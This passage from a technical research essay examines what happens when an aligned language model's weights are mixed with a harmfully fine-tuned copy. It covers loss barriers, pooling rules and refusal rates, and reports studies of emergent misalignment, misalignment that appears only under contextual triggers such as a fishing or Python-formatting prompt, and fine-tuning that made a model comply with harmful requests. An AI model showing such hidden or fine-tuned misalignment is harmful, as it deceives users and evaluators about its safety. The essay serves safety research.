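On the first path, loss rises evenly from one endpoint to the other, so there is a large barrier when measured against the average of the two endpoint losses, but none when measured against a straight line between them. On the second path, the model halfway along is almost as unsafe as the harmful endpoint. Comparing it only with the worse endpoint would miss this, because it is still slightly safer than that endpoint.

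Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define connectivity along the straight line between two models, but also require the endpoints to have similar losses. By that definition, a safe and an unsafe model can never be connected when the loss measures refusals, though they may be connected when it measures prediction of ordinary text. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, warn that if two models differ greatly in performance, the absence of a barrier doesn't mean a mixture of them performs well.

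The straight-line baseline also has a weakness when safety drops suddenly, because the size of the barrier depends on where the drop occurs. If the loss jumps from 0.2 to 2.2 at a single α, the barrier is 2(1 − α), which is 1.8 for a jump at 0.1 but only 0.2 for a jump at 0.9. Juneja and colleagues avoid this by using the convexity gap, which is the largest straight-line barrier on any part of the path. For a part that starts just before the jump, the baseline is still near 0.2 when the loss reaches 2.2, so the gap is close to 2.0 wherever the jump occurs. If the loss rises evenly, the gap is zero. The convexity gap of a refusal loss would therefore be a useful single number for distinguishing a sudden drop in safety from a gradual one, as long as the tested points are close together.

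### Why a shared parent usually removes the barrier

The second-order formula from the previous section works for loss as well as for logits. It gives the height of the loss above the straight line as about

−½ α(1 − α) ΔᵀHΔ,

where Δ is the weight difference and H now contains the second derivatives of the loss. The expression is positive only if the loss curves downwards along the line. Near a well-trained model, loss usually curves upwards in most directions, like the inside of a bowl, so two models in the same bowl have no barrier between them. A barrier needs a line long enough to leave the bowl.

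Frankle and colleagues tested how much shared training two image classifiers need to stay connected by a low-loss linear path. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and finished training the copies with the data in different orders. When they made the copies before any training, the error halfway between the finished networks rose to the level of guessing for all but the smallest architecture. ResNet-20, a small classifier, needed only 3% of its training before copying for the finished copies to be connected, while ResNet-50, trained on a larger set of images, needed 20%. Giving the late ResNet-20 copies a full training run of their own made no difference, so their shorter separate training did not explain the result.

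An aligned language model and its fine-tuned copy share all of pre-training and alignment training, so they separate much later than these networks did. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) similarly reports that image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights made similar mistakes, had weights that stayed close together and ended up in the same low-loss basin, while models trained from random weights did not.

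### Matching the neurons of independently trained models

Separately trained networks can have a loss barrier between them even if they compute the same function. Take a network with two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds their outputs. With weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1), it computes the absolute value of the input, so 3 and −3 both give 3. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and a network with those weights always outputs zero. Swapping the two units of one network before averaging makes the weights identical, which removes the barrier.

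According to *REPAIR* (2022), Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if the layers are wide enough, almost any two solutions that training finds for the same task have a loss barrier near zero between them once their neurons are put in matching order. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) matched the neurons of large, independently trained ResNets in seconds to minutes and found no barrier between the networks, but matching did not work for narrow networks.

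The weights of transformers, the architecture of modern language models, can be rearranged in more ways. For example, the query and key matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse transpose changes the weights but not the behaviour. By accounting for several kinds of rearrangement, Theus and colleagues found the first straight paths with low or no loss barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models.

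Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to larger models. They rearranged both models, where earlier methods rearranged only one, and used gradient descent to find the arrangements that gave the lowest loss on the line between them. The loss barrier on Wikipedia text was close to zero for language models with 160 million weights and small for models with billions.

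Rearranging a model's neurons in these ways doesn't change its behaviour, but it can change the loss barrier between two models from high to almost zero. A barrier in the raw weights is therefore poor evidence that two independently trained models behave differently. If matching neurons eventually produces low-loss paths between most pairs of competent language models, such a path will also be weak evidence that two models behave alike. An aligned model and its fine-tuned copy start with their neurons in the same order, so a barrier between them is less likely to result from neuron order alone.

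Independently trained networks can often be joined by a curved low-loss path even without matching. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built such paths between image generators, and between small models that link images to text, by moving some layers of one model towards the other and retraining after each step. Every point on these paths has low loss because of this retraining.

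### A small peak near each end

Loss or accuracy can also vary along a path that has no barrier. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 ResNet-20 image classifiers, paired them, matched the neurons within each pair and tested 25 mixtures of each pair. Accuracy rose slightly near both endpoints before falling towards the middle. In networks 16 times the usual width, mixing in 10% of the other model raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. The same mixture lowered accuracy by 0.07 points when the neurons had not been matched. A step of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

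The gain was much larger, about 1.5 points, in networks that had lost 95% of their weights and dropped from about 94.5% to 74.6% accuracy. A barrier measures only the worst point on a path, so it doesn't reflect these peaks. The effect is too small to matter for most purposes, and better image recognition doesn't imply better refusal of harmful requests.

Kiss and colleagues also moved their classifiers up to five times further in random directions. Accuracy stayed almost constant for a short range and then dropped sharply. The safety basin has a similar shape, and these classifiers had no safety training, which adds to the evidence that the shape is not specific to refusal.

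### Classifiers that learned different rules from the same data

Juneja and colleagues (2022) tested whether models on opposite sides of a barrier behave differently. They studied 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model that is tiny by current standards. The copies had been fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of a small output layer.

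The researchers mixed the weights of every pair of models in steps of 0.1, measured the loss on 512 MNLI examples and grouped the models by convexity gap. The models formed two clusters, with low gaps within each and higher gaps between them. To find out what the clusters had learned, the researchers used HANS, a test where simple shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat" share their main words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. They repeated the experiment on QQP, where the task is to identify duplicate questions, and on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

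| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS word-overlap pairs, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP with reordered words, F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, correlation with correct labels | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA from new sources, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the clusters differ by half a point on the ordinary test and by 20 points on HANS. The 12 models in the smaller cluster relied mostly on shared words, while those in the larger one relied more on sentence structure. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. The two QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on the reordered questions, and the smaller CoLA cluster contains only one of the 48 models.

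The clusters may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pre-training, had barriers of similar size without clear clusters. Today's models have far more pre-training than RoBERTa, so an aligned model's fine-tuned copies might not form clusters either.

Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the two kinds of MNLI model along which the ordinary loss stayed almost constant but the loss on HANS rose to a peak. Models with nearly the same MNLI loss therefore handled the HANS sentences quite differently. The HANS loss also varied along straight lines between models of the same kind. Between two models that relied on shared words, it was much lower in the middle than at either end. These results bear more directly on safety because they show that the loss can stay nearly constant on one dataset while changing greatly on another.

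### Image models that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained networks to behave differently. Like the BERT experiments, theirs are older and used small networks, in this case image classifiers. They added a 3-by-3-pixel box to small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the box's position indicated the correct answer. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained on images without it had to recognise the object. A curved low-loss path connected the two kinds of network, but no straight one did, even after matching.

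They then took networks that relied on the boxes and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes to see whether the reliance would go away. The table gives accuracy for networks originally trained on data in which 80% of images had boxes.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Wrong object, correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small steps | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
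| Ordinary, medium steps | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Connectivity-based | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning with small steps, the network still relied on the box, even when the picture showed something else. The third method adds two terms to the training loss. One creates a barrier on the line back to the original network, and the other makes the network's internal signals similar with and without the box. This method almost completely removed the reliance on the box. All three networks score about 70% on the test without boxes, so that test can't be used to tell them apart.

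The third method's success is limited evidence about barriers, because its second term directly trains the network to ignore the box. Lubana and colleagues report that both terms were necessary. The barrier term produces a network that works differently, and the second term determines how it differs.

From these experiments they conjecture that two low-loss models must rely on different features of the input if no rearrangement can remove the barrier between them. They explicitly do not claim the reverse, that models without a barrier rely on the same features, although Adilova and colleagues describe the conjecture that way. A simple linear model shows why the reverse can fail. Suppose its inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, and it should output their common value. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both do this perfectly, and so does every mixture of the two, so the loss is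 zero along the whole path. For a new input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the outputs at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 1, 0.5 and 0.

If two models behaved differently only on harmful requests, the loss on ordinary prompts would stay flat along the path between them while behaviour on harmful requests went from one extreme to the other. Lubana and colleagues regard such exceptions as mainly theoretical for networks trained in the usual way. Other findings are mixed. According to Adilova and colleagues' review, one group found similar features in every layer of connected models, while another found that models within a connected region functioned differently.

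### A proposed guarantee for mixtures

Yang and colleagues offer a proof that mixing an instruct model with a thinking model is safe in the sense of not breaking either. For every α from 0 to 1, their proposition states that

L(θ(α)) ≤ max[L(θ_instruct), L(θ_thinking)] + ε,

where L is the task loss and ε is a small tolerance. If this held for any loss and any pair with a common parent, it would be a strong result for safety too.

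The proof has three steps. First, both models come from the same pre-trained model. Second, fine-tuned models stay in the same basin as their parent, which the proof cites as a theorem from *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*. Third, a basin is a connected region of low loss, so the line between two points in it stays inside, "assuming" that the basin is approximately convex.

The second step treats an observation about image models as a general rule. Sharing a parent makes a loss barrier between two models less likely but does not rule it out. Juneja and colleagues found large barriers between some pairs of MNLI classifiers, even though all the classifiers came from the same BERT weights. These classifiers had different random output layers, so they did not quite share a starting point, and training the output layer first did shrink the barriers. But the CoLA models appear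 to have differed only in the order of the data, and one of the 48 still had a barrier between it and the rest.

The last step assumes most of what it is meant to prove. A region shaped like the letter C is connected, but the straight line between its tips goes outside it. Only convexity rules this out, and if the low-loss region is convex, the line between two endpoints in it has low loss by definition. The proposition also doesn't give ε a value, so no measurement could contradict it.

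As experimental support, Yang and colleagues report that the instruct and thinking models' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. But a high cosine can't show that behaviour is unchanged. For two sets of weights of equal length, a cosine of 0.99 still allows a difference of 14% of that length. Even a much smaller change can matter. After Chen and colleagues' harmful AdvBench run, Qwen2.5-7B started complying with harmful requests, although the cosine between its weights before and after was about 0.999999999.

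The bound also fails for at least one practical measure of performance. In the middle of Wu and colleagues' path between Qwen3-4B models, instruction-following accuracy was nearly 15 points below that of the worse endpoint. Accuracy and loss are different measures, but a guarantee about loss would be of little use if accuracy could still fall this far.

### Why average loss hardly constrains refusal

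Even if the proposition were true for ordinary text, it would barely restrict how a mixture responds to harmful requests. If such requests make up a fraction f of the test data and the loss on the rest stays the same, their average loss can rise by ε/f without breaking the bound. In the two-word example from the previous section, a complete switch from refusal to compliance lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 99.75% to 0.25%, which raises the loss on that word by about 6. If one test item in 10,000 switches this way, the average loss rises by 0.0006. With ε = 0.01, the mixture could comply with every harmful request and stay within the bound, as long as these requests made up less than about one item in 600.

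Measuring the loss only on harmful requests avoids this dilution. But if one endpoint complies with all of them, a bound relative to the worse endpoint permits every mixture to do the same. The bound is informative only when both endpoints reliably refuse these requests, as an instruct model and a thinking model might.

In that case it can limit the attack success rate directly. Let p be the probability that a model refuses a given harmful prompt, and let its refusal loss be −log p. For any p, the chance of not refusing is at most the refusal loss:

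1 − p ≤ −log p.

If ASR counts every answer that isn't a refusal, and both endpoints have an average refusal loss of 0.05 while no mixture exceeds 0.06, then no mixture has an expected ASR above 6% on the tested prompts. This would be a real safety result, but only for those prompts and the measured values of α. Greedy decoding needs a separate check because it can make compliance certain on a prompt where sampling would produce it only slightly more than half the time.

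Flat loss on ordinary text along the path suggests instead that the mixtures remain competent. This is not reassuring when the endpoints are an aligned model and a harmful copy, because a fluent mixture that complies with harmful requests is more useful to an attacker than a broken one. A loss barrier on ordinary text means that some mixtures are damaged, so a high attack success rate (ASR) there could come from incoherent answers. The barrier may also indicate that the endpoints work differently, but not which of them is safer. When neither kind of loss has been measured, a shared parent is a reason to expect the mixtures to be fluent, but not to expect them to be safe.

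## Whether an intermediate model has mixed dispositions

Suppose a fluent mixture of an aligned model and a harmful copy gives harmful answers half the time. It may act like one parent or the other at random, so the same request sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes full instructions. It may follow a compromise policy and often give answers that neither parent usually would, such as a warning followed by vague instructions. Or it may be reliably safe on some requests and reliably harmful on others, in which case the 50% rate depends mainly on which requests are in the benchmark.

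### What repeated sampling would show

Sampling one answer per prompt can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose a tester instead samples 20 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1 and counts the harmful ones. If each answer follows one parent at random, most counts will be near 10, and almost every answer will be a clear refusal or clear compliance. If the model's answers are a compromise between the parents, the counts may also be in the middle, but many answers will be hedged, and the counts will depend on how the judge classifies them. If the model behaves like one parent on some prompts and like the other on the rest, most counts will be close to 0 or 20.

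Greedy decoding would hide the difference. It should return the same answer every time, so any model would seem to be divided by prompt.

Taking too few samples per prompt can also make a model that answers randomly look like one that is consistently harmful on some prompts and consistently safe on others. If the chance of a harmful answer is one half on every prompt, three samples all agree a quarter of the time, while ten all agree only 0.2% of the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. Three may be enough to estimate the average rate of harmful answers, but not to distinguish these two kinds of model.

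The parent models need the same test, because ordinary models are also inconsistent. In the same paper, the average rate of flips between refusing and complying was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Random choice and compromise have exact versions in statistics, where pooling rules combine several probability distributions into one. If the parents give an outcome o the probabilities p_aligned(o) and p_tuned(o), the two standard rules are

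linear: p(o) = (1 − α) p_aligned(o) + α p_tuned(o),

logarithmic: p(o) = p_aligned(o)^(1−α) p_tuned(o)^α / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 0.5, linear pooling averages the two probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, takes the square root and renormalises.

| Model | Refuse | Hedge | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned parent | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Harmful parent | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
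| Linear pool, α = 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.455 |
| Logarithmic pool, α = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Linear pool, α = 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Logarithmic pool, α = 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Linear pooling is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen parent answer, with probabilities 1 − α and α, so hedging is never more common than in the parent that hedges more. Logarithmic pooling favours outcomes that neither parent makes very unlikely. At α = 0.5, an outcome with probability 0.90 in one parent and 0.01 in the other gets a weight of √(0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095, while hedging, which has probability 0.09 in both, keeps a weight of 0.09. After renormalisation, hedging is more than three times as likely as in either parent.

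If refusal and compliance are the only outcomes, and one parent is as likely to comply with a prompt as the other is to refuse it, linear and logarithmic pooling both give a 50% probability of compliance at the midpoint. The two rules can then be distinguished only at other values of α. As α changes, the probability of compliance for each prompt follows a straight line under linear pooling and an S-curve under logarithmic pooling.

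Because a language model writes one token at a time, it can imitate a random choice between its two parents only by inferring from the text so far which parent is likely to be writing. Suppose an answer begins with "Sorry", which has a probability of 0.90 under the aligned parent and 0.01 under the harmful one. If the two were equally likely to be chosen, the chance that the aligned parent is writing is 0.90/0.91, or 99%. The model would then have to weight the aligned parent's probabilities by 0.99 for the next token, instead of 0.5. A single network could learn to do this, but averaging the parents' parameters gives no particular reason to expect it.

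### Averaged weights as an approximate logarithmic pool

Averaging two models' logits and applying softmax gives exactly the logarithmic pool. Averaging their weights gives the same logits only to first order in the weight difference, because of the curvature described in the section on gradual probabilities.

Modest errors in the logits can greatly change the share of hedged answers. In the example above, if curvature lowered the logit for hedging by 1.6 at the midpoint, the share would fall from 32% to 9%, the same as under linear pooling. If curvature raised the logit by 1, the share would be 56%. The share at a single α is therefore weak evidence about which rule the mixture follows.

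Some evidence supports the approximation for models fine-tuned from the same base model. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the features of a weight-averaged model are approximately the average of the original models' features at each layer. If this were exact at the last layer before the output layer, and the original models shared an output layer, the averaged model's output distribution would be a logarithmic pool of theirs.

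The approximation was much worse for the independently trained image classifiers of Kiss and colleagues, even after they matched neurons between the networks. Near an endpoint, mixing the weights moved the logits in a very different direction from mixing the logits. Mixing the weights also brought the predictions only slightly closer to those of an equal logit mixture. These networks had no shared training, so the approximation should be better for an aligned model and its fine-tuned copy.

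Kiss and colleagues also tested whether mixing a small share of a second network into a first transfers the second network's predictions. Mixing in 10% changed about 120 of 10,000 predictions, 111 of them to the first network's second choice. About 60 of the changes corrected errors. The second network was right on 41 of those images, but an unrelated third network was right on 39. The mixing seems to have changed the first network's close predictions without transferring the second network's answers. If refusal works similarly, a small share of a harmful model would first affect the requests that the aligned model was already close to answering, so the mixed model would answer some harmful prompts and refuse others.

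### Theorems about pooled agents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, analyse both pooling rules in a theory of how smaller agents could combine into a larger one. They treat any probability distribution Pᵢ as an agent and define its utility for an outcome o as log Pᵢ(o). They chose this utility because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text. An agent's gain from joining a pool P is

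Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ] = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where E is an average over outcomes drawn from the distribution in its subscript, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A positive Δᵢ means that the pool concentrates on the agent's favoured outcomes even more than the agent itself does.

Lee and colleagues prove that under linear pooling, no agent can gain unless another loses. This follows from the formula for Δᵢ. The entropy of a linear pool is at least the weighted average of its members' entropies, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the weighted average of the gains is at most zero.

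With only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling has the same limit. If agent i gives compliance the probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the gain is

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log[xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)].

If the parents comply with probabilities 0.01 and 0.99, the equal pool has x = 0.5 and each parent's gain is −2.25. If both parents comply less than half the time, or both comply more than half the time, one gains and the other loses.

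With three or more outcomes, all members of a logarithmic pool can gain. Suppose one model refuses 89.9% of the time, changes the subject 10% of the time and asks a question 0.1% of the time, and another has the last two figures reversed. Their equal logarithmic pool refuses 97.8% of the time, and each model gains about 0.13. Pooling makes their shared habit of refusing more likely and each model's distinctive habit less likely. To the extent that averaging weights resembles logarithmic pooling, a mixture of two mostly safe models with different faults could be safer than either.

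Adding a third outcome doesn't help if the parents favour opposite outcomes. In the table's example of refusing, hedging and complying, each parent's gain is about −2.0 at the midpoint under both pooling rules. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups of agents, no choice of positive weights lets every agent gain.

### Do the assumptions fit an interpolated network?

The theory requires a finite set of outcomes, each with a probability above zero, and softmax provides this for the next token. But the theory covers a single moment, while refusal can depend on many tokens. The results for logarithmic pools apply to averaged weights only as far as the first-order approximation holds.

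The definition of utility as log-probability is harder to accept. A model can give a high probability to a spelling mistake simply because the mistake is common, which is weak evidence that the model prefers it. Alignment training also rewards whole answers, so it does not maximise log-probability alone.

Another theorem in the paper shows that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different components. For example, the aligned parent in the table is exactly the equal pool of the harmful parent and a model that refuses 99.89% of the time, but this does not make the aligned parent half harmful. Being able to write a midpoint model as a pool of two dispositions is therefore no evidence that both exist as separate parts of the network. Lee and colleagues present their theory as a mathematical baseline and do not claim that its components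 correspond to identifiable parts of a trained model.

They also prove a version of the Waluigi effect, the idea that training a model to have a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. If the weight on a benevolent component rises while the overall output barely changes, the weight on some opposing component has to rise too. This result doesn't apply to a path between two opposed parents, because their shares add up to 1. Increasing the aligned share reduces the harmful one, and the output has to change.

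### Scaling a disposition with the weights

Experiments on weight directions show more directly that a broad tendency can vary in strength. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. Subtracting one from the other gives the direction

w = θ₊ − θ₋,

and they add or subtract multiples of w to change a model's behaviour. Unlike in an ordinary weight difference, changes that both copies share, such as a new answer length, should largely cancel out.

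Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and to induce misalignment. The effects often carried over to unfamiliar prompts better than those of activation steering. When fine-tuning on other tasks had made models more sycophantic or less likely to refuse, the method partly reversed these changes while preserving the task gains. An "evil" direction was similar to the weight changes from fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. This similarity is preliminary evidence that developers could monitor the weights for harmful dispositions, even ones that no test prompt reveals.

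*Personality Vector* (2025) scaled weight differences for personality traits and scored the models with a standard questionnaire. Each trait's score correlated with the scaling coefficient at above 0.9. Coefficients below 1 gave scores between those of the original and the fine-tuned model, and coefficients above 1 exaggerated the trait. Rofin and colleagues found that the probability of positive sentiment in generated text also rose smoothly along their interpolation path.

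All of these results are compatible with each of the three explanations. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 3 has the same average as one that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half. A smoothly rising trait score therefore shows that the average can be adjusted, but not how the individual answers are distributed.

Internal signals show a similar dose effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) added signals along a small set of directions inside a model with 14 billion weights that had received no harmful fine-tuning. Stronger signals raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Removing the same directions throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered the share from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

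A student project is one of the few to measure how token probabilities change as a misaligned adapter grows stronger. The students trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, then multiplied its strength by five. They asked the model to choose historical dinner guests, began its answer with "Some great choices would be", and recorded the probabilities of the next token.

| Adapter strength (α) | "Albert" | "Leonardo" | Ten names linked to dictators, combined |
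|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6% | 5.0% | about 0% |
| 1 | 7.8% | 12.8% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1.58% |

The dictators' names become more likely as the adapter gets stronger, but the model doesn't behave like a logarithmic pool extended to α = 5. Under that rule, the log-odds of "Leonardo" over "Albert" would change at a constant rate. They rise from −1.0 to 0.5 between strengths 0 and 1, so they would reach 6.5 at strength 5, but the measured value is 0.6. The first-order approximation has clearly failed by then, although it could still hold between 0 and 1.

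The rate of misaligned answers rose only from 10.2% to 15.2% between strengths of 1 and 5, while the average coherence score fell from 93 to 68. Much of the extra strength seems to have damaged the model instead of strengthening its disposition. The project tested one model and one adapter from a single training run.

### General and narrow misalignment

How broadly the midpoint can misbehave also depends on what the harmful endpoint has learned. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn only to give bad medical advice, or it could become harmful in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found both solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, but they had to add a KL penalty to the training loss to get the narrow one. The general solution had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations. Different harmful datasets also led to the same internal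 direction for general misalignment.

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, suggested that it occurs because the training changes the character the model plays. In his view, a generally bad assistant is a more familiar character than one who is malicious in Python code and ethical everywhere else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as still contested.

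On a path to a general solution, one disposition could grow stronger across many topics at once. A model with a narrow solution would stay safe on most topics, so whether it behaved safely would depend on the prompt even at α = 1. The general solution is more robust to perturbations, which suggests that it might survive some mixing with the aligned model. But it may not withstand movement towards the aligned weights, because that is the direction most likely to remove it.

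The harmful endpoint may not have one stable disposition either. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente asked four large models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing various characters. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced the models' consistency within a character by an average of 65%, and fine-tuning on secure code reduced it less. A midpoint model's inconsistency could therefore come from one of the endpoints, which is another reason to sample the endpoints repeatedly as well.

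### Harm that appears only in familiar contexts

A low average can hide a strong disposition if the test prompts don't bring it out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing something poisonous. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions unrelated to food. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

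The model gave no misaligned answers in 800 samples, which rules out, with 95% confidence, an average misalignment rate above about 0.4% on those eight questions. More samples of the same questions would have lowered that limit without revealing the problem, which took different prompts to find.

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. In every mix with up to 90% insecure code, the misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When they added a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% with 90%.

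GPT-4o's misalignment rose steeply with the coding prompt, with most of it present at 20% bad data, but almost none appeared without that prompt even at 90%. On some questions, the misalignment rate peaked at an intermediate share of bad data, and the researchers confirmed with six training runs per share that this was not noise.

Later safety training reduced the harm but didn't fully remove it. After 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code seemed safe on the standard questions, but with the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions.

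These results support a division by prompt, but not a strict one. Even in a fishing context, more than nine in ten answers were harmless, so the prompt changed the odds of a harmful answer but didn't fully determine whether one occurred. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that the prompt matters. They could use the models' internal signals on questions before harmful fine-tuning to predict which questions would get badly aligned answers afterward.

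Dubiński and colleagues varied the training data instead of α. They did not test averaging with the aligned parent, which could weaken the response to triggers along with the rest of the fine-tuned behavior, or could remove the harm that appears without a trigger before the triggered harm. They reproduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run the same prompts on models along an interpolation path.

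### What researchers have tested at intermediate points

Of the three explanations, compromise in the form of logarithmic pooling has been tested most directly, but only in Kiss and colleagues' image classifiers. The half-refusing answer about fake credit cards that Liu and colleagues reported is a clear compromise in a language model, but it came from mixing outputs, which by construction produces a logarithmic pool at each token.

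Merged adapters provide some evidence about how conflict between parents affects a mixture. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 adapters on different families of puzzles and averaged them in pairs. Compared with sending each question to the right specialist, merging lost the most accuracy when the parents often disagreed confidently. An aligned model and a harmful copy disagree confidently about most harmful requests, so their mixtures may be especially unlike either parent on those requests. But linear and logarithmic pooling both predict this loss. If one parent gives the right answer with a probability of 0.90 and the other with 0.01, linear pooling gives it a probability of 0.455, and logarithmic pooling can make it lower still.

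Wu and colleagues' mixtures of instruct and thinking models give indirect evidence on division by prompt. At α = 0.4, average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 55.8%, but the model solved 90.0% of them at least once in 64 attempts. The two figures would be equal if it had solved each problem either always or never, so at least 34% of the problems must have had both right and wrong answers. The instruct model alone had a 30-point gap, so most of this inconsistency did not come from mixing. The differences between benchmarks at α = 0.55 show that prompts also mattered.

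The refusal rates in the earlier sections are averages over whole benchmarks, so they can't show whether an intermediate model chooses randomly between refusing and complying on each prompt, or consistently refuses some prompts and complies with others. The style sweeps of Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis have the same limit because their smooth curves are averages over a thousand story prompts.

A direct test would sample at least 20 answers to each harmful request at each of several values of α, with some requests worded to resemble the harmful training data. It would then calculate how probable each answer is under the aligned and fine-tuned models. If the intermediate model randomly behaves like one or the other in each answer, almost every answer will be typical of one model and very unlikely under the other. If it follows a compromise policy, many answers will be moderately likely under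 both.
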